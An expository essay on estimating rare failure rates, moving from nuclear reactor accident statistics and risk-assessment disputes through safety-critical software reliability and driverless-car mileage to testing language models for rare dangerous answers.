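The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2013) uses the same three, which become five if each melted core at Fukushima counts separately. Raju adds Greifswald and two accidents at Saint-Laurent, for a total of eight. The first Saint-Laurent accident melted only about 50 kilograms of fuel. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use a list by the physicist Thomas Cochran that also includes experimental reactors and prototypes. The list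 has ten entries, or twelve if Fukushima counts as three.

A reference class is the set of plants, years and events over which an analyst counts accidents. The table applies several choices of reference class to the IAEA's total of 20,551 reactor-years as of January 2026.

| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima (as one), without Chernobyl | 2 | 20,551 | 1 in 10,300 |
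| The three best-known accidents, Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,551 | 1 in 6,900 |
| The same, Fukushima as three | 5 | 20,551 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Partial melts at commercial plants as well | 8 | 20,551 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Experimental and prototype reactors as well | 12 | 20,551 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Since 1990 only, Fukushima as one | 1 | about 15,500 | 1 in 15,500 |
| Since 1990 only, Fukushima as three | 3 | about 15,500 | 1 in 5,200 |

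The highest rate is nine times the lowest. Some rows are also slightly skewed because they count accidents and operating time for different sets of reactors. An analyst who leaves out Chernobyl should also leave out the accident-free years of other reactors of its type, and one who adds accidents at experimental reactors should add those reactors' operating time.

The small number of accidents creates even more uncertainty than the choice of which accidents to count. Even if everyone agreed on three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years, the 95 percent range for the true rate would run from about one accident in 33,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300, a factor of 14.

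Raju considers it incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contributed to the total of reactor-years. He is right about the average rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so Fukushima should count once when estimating how long the world will wait for its next accident. Counted this way, there were three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years, or one about every 16 years for 417 reactors. Because the three meltdowns shared a cause, they also narrow the statistical uncertainty no more than a single accident would.

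Two months after Fukushima, a French engineer and an economist wrote in a newspaper that the risk of an accident in Europe within 30 years was more than 100 percent. According to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, they had divided four exploded reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by 143 reactors and 30 years. The result, 1.2, is the expected number of accidents, not a probability. The probability of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70 percent. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers it to 46 percent.

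Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, reconstructed a list of accidents from the literature and used the International Nuclear Event Scale, which grades events from 1 to 7. They estimated a 14 percent chance that five randomly chosen years would include a level 7 accident, the grade of Chernobyl and Fukushima, and a 67 percent chance of one at level 4 or above. At steady rates, that is a level 7 accident about every 33 years and one at level 4 or above about every four and a half years. They warned that the definition of an accident is fuzzy.

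### Have reactors become safer?

All the rates in the table treat each year as equally informative. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested this assumption by fitting four models to the same ten accidents, counting Fukushima as one.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, with a prior from risk assessments | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 1.08 |
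| Steadily falling rate | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 500 | 44 |

In the third model, the accident rate falls by about 11 percent a year. Most of the ten accidents happened early, when the world had few reactors, so the best fit is a steep decline that ends close to the figures from risk assessments.

In the fourth model, the evidence from all earlier years keeps only 81 percent of its weight each year. By 2010, the Greifswald accident of 1989 counted as 0.81^21, or about 1 percent of an accident, and all nine earlier accidents together counted as about 2.5 percent of one. A single new accident therefore multiplied the estimate by about 40. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report a tenfold increase in their abstract, but their results show a 44-fold one. The jump mostly reflects how quickly the model discounts old evidence. It seems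 odd that people would have learned so much about reactor safety from one accident, when the plant had stood on the same low ground since it opened.

After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting (2016) also analysed core-melt accidents. They estimated a rate of one accident per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning from past accidents, depending on which of two databases they used.

These results can disagree because the record is short. Raju's list has six accidents if Fukushima is counted once. Five happened in the first 5,061 reactor-years, up to 1989, and one in the 15,500 since. If the rate had never changed, the chance of at least five of the six falling in the first quarter of the record would be about 0.4 percent. This overstates the evidence of improvement, because the dividing line comes just after an accident. If we split the record into equal halves, the first still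 has five accidents and the second has one, but a constant rate would put at least five in the first half 11 percent of the time. Reactors have probably become safer, but we cannot tell by how much from accident counts alone.

### When small failures grow

Researchers can also make up for the shortage of large accidents by studying smaller ones. Sornette and his colleagues used a database by Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, of 99 events from 1952 to 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. After Chernobyl, the rate of such events dropped by about 70 percent, but the proportion that became very costly did not change noticeably. They concluded that plants had become much better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from growing.

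Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, expanded the database to 174 events and analysed those that cost at least $20 million. After about 1980, the typical event became cheaper, with a median cost of $77 million instead of $283 million, but the most extreme events became relatively more common. They described the later costs with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x is

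(u/x)^α

where u is the smallest cost included and α is about 0.55. An event at least ten times as costly is then only 3.5 times as rare, since 10^0.55 is about 3.5. F. R. Farmer had wanted exactly the opposite in 1967, when he proposed that an accident ten times as large should be more than ten times as rare. On the fitted curve, most of the expected cost comes from the largest accidents, and Fukushima alone made up nearly 60 percent of the total for all 174 events.

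From this they forecast a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, as Chernobyl within 27 and as Fukushima within 50. They later revised the last figure to between 60 and 150 years. The far end of the curve depends almost entirely on Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the revision is not surprising. Cost is also a mixed measure that includes fines, lost electricity and $6 million for each death, and it depends on wind direction. Their estimate of frequency is firmer. They estimate that the fleet now has about one event a year costing over $20 million, which is often enough to reveal within a decade whether the estimate is wrong.

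### One in 1.6 million

Manufacturers claim far lower rates for new designs. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) reports that the French company Areva told a British regulator to expect core damage in its new EPR reactor about once in 1.6 million years. That is about 230 times lower than the rate of three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years, and at least 100 times lower than any rate in the table of counts. The few EPRs in operation have run for a total of about 20 reactor-years. That record alone shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 7 reactor-years.

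Raju tested a similar Areva figure, 7.08 × 10^-7 per reactor-year, against the eight accidents on his list, which happened in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. He started with a prior that treats every rate as equally likely. When a claimed rate λ is very low, the probability that the true rate is no higher is then approximately

(λT)^(n+1)/(n + 1)!

where n is the number of accidents in T reactor-years. Here λT is 0.011 and n is 8, which gives about 5 × 10^-24. He concluded that risk assessment is seriously flawed as a method.

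This calculation shows that reactors in general did not have the rate claimed for the EPR, but it does not test Areva's claim that the EPR was much safer than other reactors. Raju recognised this and tried a second model in which reactors improve as experience accumulates, which raised the probability to 3 × 10^-16. But he limited the improvement since the earliest commercial reactors to a factor of 50, whereas Areva's figure is over 700 times lower than the average rate in his data. He had therefore almost ruled out Areva's claim before considering any evidence about the EPR itself.

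It is fairer to test the rates that analysts calculated for operating plants. Sornette and his colleagues put these between 10^-4 and 10^-5 per reactor-year for light-water reactors.

| Calculated rate | Accidents expected in 20,551 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 2.1 | 34% | 2% |
| 10^-5 | 0.21 | 0.1% | less than 1 in 10 million |

Three accidents would not be surprising at a rate of 10^-4, but they would be at 10^-5. Six accidents, the total on the commercial list with Fukushima counted once, would be surprising even at 10^-4. Downer and Ramana write that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. This is true of the lower assessments, but accidents have not exceeded the higher ones by nearly as much. The record also includes Soviet and gas-cooled reactors, to which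 these calculated rates did not apply.

Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists in risk assessment also reply that most assessments cover only normal operation, or only faults that start inside the plant, so the tsunami at Fukushima does not contradict them. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means that nobody should present the risk estimates from these assessments as the plant's total risk.

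### A floor under very small numbers

Even a sound calculation for a new reactor might contain a mistake. In a 2010 paper, the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg argued that this possibility can matter more than the result itself when the calculated probability is very low. An analysis can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out, or because somebody made an arithmetical error. If A means that the analysis is sound, the probability of an accident is

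P(accident) = P(accident | A) × P(A) + P(accident | not A) × P(not A)

The analyst calculates only P(accident | A). For the EPR this is 1 in 1.6 million a year. Suppose that there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and that in that case the EPR is as dangerous as past reactors, with a rate of 1 in 6,900. The overall rate is then

(0.99 × 6.25 × 10^-7) + (0.01 × 1.46 × 10^-4) = 2.1 × 10^-6

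or 1 in 480,000, more than three times the claimed rate. Most of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. The next table adds an imaginary reactor with a claimed rate of 1 in 100 million.

| Chance that the analysis is badly wrong | Overall rate if the claim is 1 in 1.6 million | Overall rate if the claim is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 6.4 million |
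| 1% | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 680,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 68,000 |

In the last row, a claimed rate more than 60 times lower makes almost no difference. The chance of a mistake sets a floor on the risk, which a designer can lower only by making a mistake less likely or less harmful.

Both the chance of a mistake and the fallback rate are guesses. A badly analysed EPR may still be safer than a reactor from the 1970s, because it has a stronger containment and more separate cooling systems. If its fallback rate were 1 in 69,000, the floor would be ten times lower. Some mistakes also make a calculated rate too high. But anyone who relies on 1 in 1.6 million has to defend a value for each guess. With a fallback rate of 1 in 6,900, the chance of a serious mistake must be under about 0.4 percent to keep the overall rate within twice the claim. That seems very optimistic, because Rasmussen's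 team left cable fires out of its main analysis and many analysts have overlooked shared causes of failure.

Downer and Ramana imagine an expert who claims to be 99.9999999 percent certain that a reactor will not fail, but only 80 percent certain that this number is correct. They call such a claim almost nonsensical, because the first figure should already include the expert's doubt about it.

### Accidents as exceptions

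John Downer, a British sociologist, has argued that risk assessments keep their authority after an accident because officials treat the accident as a one-off. Supporters of nuclear power could say that Three Mile Island had an unusual steam generator, that Chernobyl had a Soviet design and a reckless crew, and that Fukushima was an old plant with a weak regulator. Each explanation is partly true, but if analysts can drop every accident from the record once they have explained it, the record will always show no accidents.

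A better response to an accident is to ask how much of the total risk its cause accounted for. Fixing that cause removes a third of the risk if reactors have only three serious weaknesses of equal size, but 1 percent if they have a hundred, in which case the next accident will probably have a different cause. The causes of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had little in common, which suggests that reactors have many serious weaknesses, although three accidents are too few to show how many.

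Utilities fixed a great deal after major accidents. Wheatley and colleagues mention that Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators for individual plants and new emergency instructions, while Fukushima prompted designs that can remove decay heat for a long time without mains or generator power. Some nuclear experts conclude that the risk is unknowable, because each accident happens at a plant somewhat different from the last. Wheatley and colleagues reply that drivers and companies also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. However, insurers have far more data, with thousands of car crashes a year.

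### The AP1000's shield building

Downer and Ramana examined how American regulators approved a new reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000. Its maker claimed that core damage would occur once in 2.4 million reactor-years and a large release of radioactivity once in 27 million. Those figures depend partly on a cooling system that needs no pumps. The reactor sits in a steel containment vessel, inside a concrete shield building with a water tank in its roof. In an emergency, valves open and water runs down over the hot steel. As the water evaporates, air rises through an opening at the top and draws in cool air through openings at the side. The tank holds enough water for about 72 hours, which is less time than Fukushima was without power.

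Arnold Gundersen, a former industry executive, objected that the openings let moist air reach the steel, which could corrode it, and would let radioactive gas escape if the steel leaked. Westinghouse answered that inspectors would find any corrosion in time, and the NRC agreed. Gundersen pointed out that inspectors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania had missed corrosion until 2009, when it had already eaten through the full thickness of the metal. Weinberg had hoped for reactors that relied on physical law, and the AP1000 partly does, since its cooling water falls without a pump, but Gundersen worried that the steel might no longer be sound when the water was needed.

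The other critic, John Ma, was a structural engineer who had worked at the NRC since its founding. He formally disagreed with the approval. Westinghouse planned to assemble the shield building from factory-made modules of steel and concrete, and about 60 percent of the wall would use a cheaper type with fewer internal steel bars. This type proved too brittle in a standard test of whether a structure bends before it breaks. Westinghouse's facilities were too limited for a second test.

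The NRC replied that the first test did not suit such a new kind of wall and that earthquakes would mostly push the wall in another direction. It accepted computer simulations in place of the second test. Ma answered that novelty was a reason for more caution, that an earthquake would load a round building in both directions at once, and that the software could not represent the joints between modules. The simulations included safety margins, but he argued that nobody could tell whether they were large enough without knowing what the missing test would have shown. The NRC approved the design despite his objections.

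Downer and Ramana conclude that the agency settled these disputes by procedure because the evidence could not settle them. They accept that the AP1000 may be safer than other reactors. They argue more broadly that engineers can usually correct their judgements by watching a product in use. When a reactor is claimed to fail only once in millions of years, engineers have almost no chance to do this, so nearly every judgement behind the claim must be right from the start.

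They also argue that reactors are likely to be unreliable for the same reason that their reliability is unknowable, since the knowledge that would improve the prediction would also improve the design. This is only partly true, because a designer who does not know how a pipe will fail can still put a strong containment around it, and a regulator can keep the plant away from a city. Such measures reduce the harm from unknown faults without making the accident rate easier to calculate. In Ma's dispute, nobody needed a precise accident rate to see that a less brittle wall would be safer, and the NRC itself conceded that his changes would make the structure more robust.

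### What regulators do with the figures

Despite their criticism, Sornette and his colleagues say that specialists have long regarded these calculations mainly as a way to compare weaknesses and discuss safety, rather than as a measure of the true risk. They consider plant-by-plant analysis very useful for improving safety barriers. A ranking can be useful even if the total risk estimate is wrong, as with the two valves at Surry, but it covers only the hazards on the list. At Fukushima, a ranking based on a 5.7-metre wave would have put tsunamis near the bottom.

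Regulators also use the totals. According to Raju, the NRC's goals are a calculated core damage frequency below 10^-4 per reactor-year and a large release frequency below 10^-6, while the Indian guideline for new plants is a core damage frequency below 10^-5. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, note that American regulators require a calculated core damage frequency before licensing a reactor and that a reported value can trigger inspections. They want regulators to stop using core damage frequency for oversight.

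Wortman and his colleagues object to the way analysts since Rasmussen's study have multiplied the rate of initiating events by the fraction of time that the plant's protections are out of order. This is correct only if the events are equally frequent whether or not the protections are working. Suppose the grid fails 0.1 times a year on average and the protections are down 0.1 percent of the time. The product is 10^-4 a year. But if grid failures are ten times as frequent while the protections are down, perhaps because storms affect both, the true rate is nearly 10^-3 a year. Wortman and his colleagues say the usual method is biased towards optimism. It can also overestimate the risk, for instance if crews postpone maintenance when a storm is coming.

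A regulator's approval also carries legal weight. Shortly after the Fukushima accident, the owner of Vermont Yankee, an ageing American plant similar in design to Fukushima, sued the state of Vermont, which wanted to close the plant on safety grounds. Downer and Ramana recount that an appeals court sided with the owner in 2013 because only the NRC could judge reactor safety. The owner later closed the plant because it was losing money.

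The United States is now trying to license reactors faster. A 2019 law required the NRC to write rules suited to any type of reactor, and the resulting framework, Part 53, relies heavily on risk assessment. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to overhaul its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Several companies seeking licences plan to cool their reactors with sodium, helium or molten salt instead of water.

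An analyst assessing a new sodium-cooled reactor needs a different reference class, because almost all of the world's 20,551 reactor-years come from other kinds of reactor. Cochran's list includes two partial melts at sodium-cooled reactors, the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California in 1959 and Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966. Raju left out Fermi 1 because he was counting commercial plants, but the analyst has good reason to count both accidents and leave out the water-cooled plants. That leaves two accidents in a few hundred reactor-years. The designers can reasonably object that both reactors were early experiments and that engineers have learned a great deal since. But the new design has no operating record to support that objection, and even if the first plant runs for 40 years without an accident, the 3/T rule will show only that its accident rate is probably below 1 in 13 per year.

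## From flight software to AI models: what a clean test record shows

A new reactor has familiar kinds of pumps and valves, but a new computer program often does a job that no earlier program did. Software does not wear out, and a program that gives a wrong answer to some input will usually give it again whenever that input returns. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers still need probabilities for software as much as for machinery, because nobody knows when such an input will next arrive.

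### A billion hours in the air

Aviation authorities want each of an airliner's most critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in 10^9 hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of them.

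A year has about 8,766 hours, so to run for 10^9 hours one machine would need

10^9/8,766 ≈ 114,000 years

That is only the average wait for one failure at the permitted rate. By the 3/T rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher would take three times as long, with no failures during that time.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, published a similar argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight, or 10^-10 per hour, which is a rate ten times lower. They calculated that testing would take 1.14 million years on one machine or 114,000 years on ten, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

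Butler and Finelli also worked out when such a test would be feasible. A flight-control computer reads about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so one failure in 10^9 flights means one in 3.6 × 10^14 inputs. Testing that many would take 1.14 million years at a tenth of a second each. If the system received only one input a month, and testers could still check ten a second, testing to the same requirement would take 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this case mostly theoretical, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. Software that shuts down a reactor is closer to this case than flight-control software is, because a plant seldom needs it.

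### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini put the difficulty in another way. Suppose a program fails at an unknown rate λ, and an assessor begins with no preference among the possible values. After t₀ hours without a failure, each value of λ has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), and multiplying by t₀ makes the weights add up to one. The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt). Averaging over all the rates gives

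∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the answer is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is one in eleven. The same formula, with an extra factor for each accident already seen, gave the odds of another reactor accident after Chernobyl. With the Jeffreys prior, the program's 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 hours becomes 71 percent.

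A stronger prior gives a better figure, but almost all of that figure then comes from the prior. Suppose an assessor wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, and can test it for only 1,000. If the prior is equivalent to b hours of earlier operation without failure, then after t₀ hours of failure-free testing the program has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. The assessor therefore has to start with b = 999,000, and the test contributes only 0.1 percent of the total.

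### Why fixing bugs does not close the gap

Programmers fix the faults that testing reveals, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the resulting improvement in a program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate, which implied that each repair cut the rate about fourfold. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

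The trend slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In records of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. In Littlewood's example from the testing of a command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

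A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood therefore recommends that an assessor of safety-critical software treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the time it has run without failure since the last repair. This is strict for a program with one trivial correction, but the assessor would need good evidence that the correction was trivial, and the most direct evidence is another long run without failure.

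### Evidence other than testing

Developers can cite a method's past successes as evidence that it will work again. If the method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor starts with no view of how often it works, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is 92 percent, far too low to support a claim of one failure in 10^9 hours. Even that figure holds only if the next project resembles the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

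Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. Experiments have found that this helps, but that the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If those failures were independent, both versions would fail together once in a million inputs. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the inputs, or once in 10,000, even if the teams work independently. Hard inputs are a shared cause of failure, like the contaminated fuel that disabled both diesel generators.

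Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. It cannot show that the specification is right, and the proof may contain mistakes.

In response, the aviation industry's software guidelines set no failure rate for software and asked for good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities were demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. The guidelines' defenders reasonably reply that the service records of recent airliners later bore out the engineers' claims. Littlewood partly concedes this, but points out that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost even though its engineers were no less competent. Engineers can evidently build very reliable software, but they have no sure way to tell before a program enters service whether it is that reliable.

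Others are more hopeful about measurement. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards leave the measurement out because they have to suit every case, so a developer who merely follows them may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

Looking back after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on how much dependability anyone can show. That depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable. Doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment imitates the real inputs and recognises wrong answers. If it cannot recognise some kind of failure, a longer test will not reveal that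 failure.

### The software at Sizewell B

The British nuclear industry had to settle these questions for Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the Suffolk coast. In June 1989 a minister told Parliament that the reactor would have a computerised primary protection system, designed to protect against all faults, and a non-computerised secondary one for the "less unlikely faults" (Hansard 1989). The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the system's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

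The plant's designers originally required the software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, which are occasions when the plant needs the system to act. According to Littlewood, assessors gathered evidence by examining how the programmers had worked and by running the code through an analysis tool called MALPAS, in the largest exercise of its kind up to then. The tool could not analyse some of the more complex parts of the code. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme of tests on a representative set of the equipment. The testing before licensing was intensive, but the inputs did not occur in the proportions that the plant would produce, so nobody could derive a failure rate from the results.

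The experts agreed that this evidence supported a failure rate of 10^-3 per demand, but not 10^-4. When the safety case for the whole plant was re-examined, 10^-3 turned out to be enough. Whether it was justified to relax the requirement to fit the evidence depends on the rest of the plant, which can be designed to tolerate software of modest reliability. Suppose that faults which only the software can handle occur once in 1,000 years. At 10^-3 failures per demand, the plant would then go unprotected once in a million years. For more common faults, a secondary system backs up the software, and both would have to fail to leave the plant unprotected.

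Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software*, also report that the licensing of a reactor's software-based protection system, which they do not name, rested on qualitative arguments. At Sizewell B, statistical testing followed after the licence. If a program fails on a fraction p of demands, it passes n independent demands with probability (1 − p)^n. To have 99 percent confidence that p is at most 10^-3, the testers need this probability to be no more than 1 percent at p = 10^-3:

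0.999^n = 0.01, so n = ln 0.01/ln 0.999 ≈ 4,600

The original requirement of 10^-4 would take about 46,000 demands. Both numbers are feasible, because a simulator can produce in minutes an emergency that might not occur at a plant for decades. If one demand failed, the testers would need about 6,600 demands in all to support 10^-3. In practice they would also repair the software, and by Littlewood's rule the count would restart from zero.

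A study group for Britain's Health and Safety Commission drew the general lesson. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, advised that a safety case should not require more reliability from software than anyone can demonstrate. They also complained that recent British experience had been very expensive for the modest reliability accepted at the end of it. The advice did not hold requirements down for long. By 2011 the protection system of the proposed British EPR had to fail no more than once in 10^9 demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini, compared with once in 10^7 at Sizewell B. (The Sizewell figure presumably covers both systems together, since the software alone needed only 10^-4.)

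A simple backup offers one way to support such numbers. Littlewood supposes that the main software fails once in 10,000 demands, and that an assessor sees a 1 percent chance of some design flaw in the backup. If the backup has no flaw, it always works. If it has one, the cautious assumption is that it fails whenever the main software does. The chance that both fail is then at most

10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6

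provided that a flaw in the backup does not make the main software any less reliable. No test could confirm a total of 10^-6 directly within a reasonable time. But testers can check the first factor, and a small hard-wired circuit is simple enough for engineers to argue about the second. The 1 percent is still a judgement, and it leaves out broken parts.

### The most pessimistic prior

Bayesian methods usually require a complete prior distribution, but most assessors can defend only one or two statements about it, like that 1 percent judgement. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only those statements. The analyst considers every prior consistent with them and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

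Suppose an assessor will say only that she is 90 percent sure that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. She wants to know how confident she can be, after n clean tests, that it fails no more than once in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 10^-4, because among the good programs that one is the least likely to pass every test. It puts the other 10 percent just above 10^-3, because among the bad programs that one is the most likely to pass. Her confidence is then at least

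0.9e^(−0.0001n)/(0.9e^(−0.0001n) + 0.1e^(−0.001n))

| Clean demands | Lowest possible confidence in 10^-3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% |
| 2,660 | 99% |
| 4,600 | 99.8% |

She reaches 99 percent after about 2,660 demands instead of 4,600, and she never had to invent the rest of her prior.

If she asks instead about her original figure of 10^-4, her confidence stays at 90 percent after any number of clean demands. The worst prior now puts the doubtful 10 percent just above 10^-4, where a program passes tests almost exactly as often as one at 10^-4. Nobody believes that a program is either exactly good enough or very slightly too bad, so the result can be too pessimistic to be useful. But it shows that she has to assume something more before tests can raise her confidence, and she can then ask whether she has grounds for that assumption.

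The same reasoning works for backups. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start from an assessor's probability that two channels are no worse than independent. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 percent sure of this. In the remaining 10 percent, the channels might always fail together, so the chance of a double failure is at most

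(0.9 × 10^-6) + (0.1 × 10^-3) ≈ 10^-4

or a hundred times the figure for independent channels. It is also about three times the geometric mean that Rasmussen's team would have used, and a critic can see which belief it depends on.

### Counting miles

Driverless cars brought the calculation to a much larger public. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the rate at which people die on American roads, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/T rule gives the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no worse:

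3/(1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to complete the test, which only works if nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that many deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive.

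Driverless cars have since accumulated miles faster than a hundred cars could have. Waymo, the American company with the largest driverless taxi service, had counted 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. At the death rate for human drivers, that distance would lead to an average of 1.4 deaths, with a one-in-four chance of none, so even a record with no deaths would have been weak evidence about that risk. The mileage provides much better evidence about injuries, which are roughly 70 times as common. By Waymo's own count, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same places.

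Analysts also have to decide which deaths to count, just as they had to decide whether to count partial meltdowns. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That death belongs in a count of all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo, but not in a count of deaths the software caused. The average for human drivers includes victims of other people's mistakes, so a fair comparison has to use the same counting rule for both.

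Companies can add billions of miles in simulation. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) warns that simulated tests may understate the risk wherever the simulator differs from the road. If half of all deaths come from situations that the simulator never produces, the estimate will still be about half the true rate after a trillion simulated miles. The paper proposes that developers prove an upper limit on the failure rate, since they cannot prove a car safe in every possible situation. Such a proof would still need an accurate description of what happens on the road.

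### Ten thousand clean prompts

The natural unit for a chatbot is one prompt and its answer, rather than an hour or a mile of operation. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts and finds no dangerous answer. By the 3/T rule, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need to test about 3 billion prompts with no dangerous answer.

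| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 prompts are all clean | Failures expected in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 1 |

The test would almost certainly expose a model that failed once in 1,000 uses. But like a clean reactor record, it is little help in distinguishing a good model from a very good one.

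A developer could run three billion prompts, whereas nobody can accumulate 300,000 reactor-years of testing. At a tenth of a cent each, the prompts would cost $3 million. Checking the answers is harder. An automatic checker that raised one false alarm per million answers would leave people 3,000 to read, and if it also missed half of the dangerous answers, the developer would need twice as many prompts for the same bound. Many harms also develop only over a long exchange or a series of actions, so a single prompt will not reveal them.

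### Estimating what the test did not show

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure rate that is too low to observe. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two kinds of method in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The first, importance sampling, deliberately uses the inputs most likely to cause the failure and then corrects for how rare they are. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which one prompt in 10 million does, and that it then fails 1 percent of the time. Ordinary testing would need about a billion prompts to find a single failure. A tester who puts the phrase in all of 10,000 prompts will see about 100 failures, and the estimate is

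(100/10,000) × 10^-7 = 10^-9

However, the tester must first find the phrase. If the search misses another phrase that also causes failures, the estimate will be too low. This is the completeness problem again, although a computer can search phrases much faster than an analyst can think of accidents.

The second kind of method can estimate the risk without finding a failure. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and with the simplest setting it picks the word with the highest. The tester records the gap between the dangerous word's score and the highest score on ordinary prompts, fits a curve to these gaps, and uses it to estimate how often the gap should close. If the gap follows a bell curve and its average is six standard deviations above zero, it will close about once in a billion prompts. But if the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger, it will close 25 times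 as often. The ordinary prompts also provide very little evidence about whether the bell curve still fits that far from its centre.

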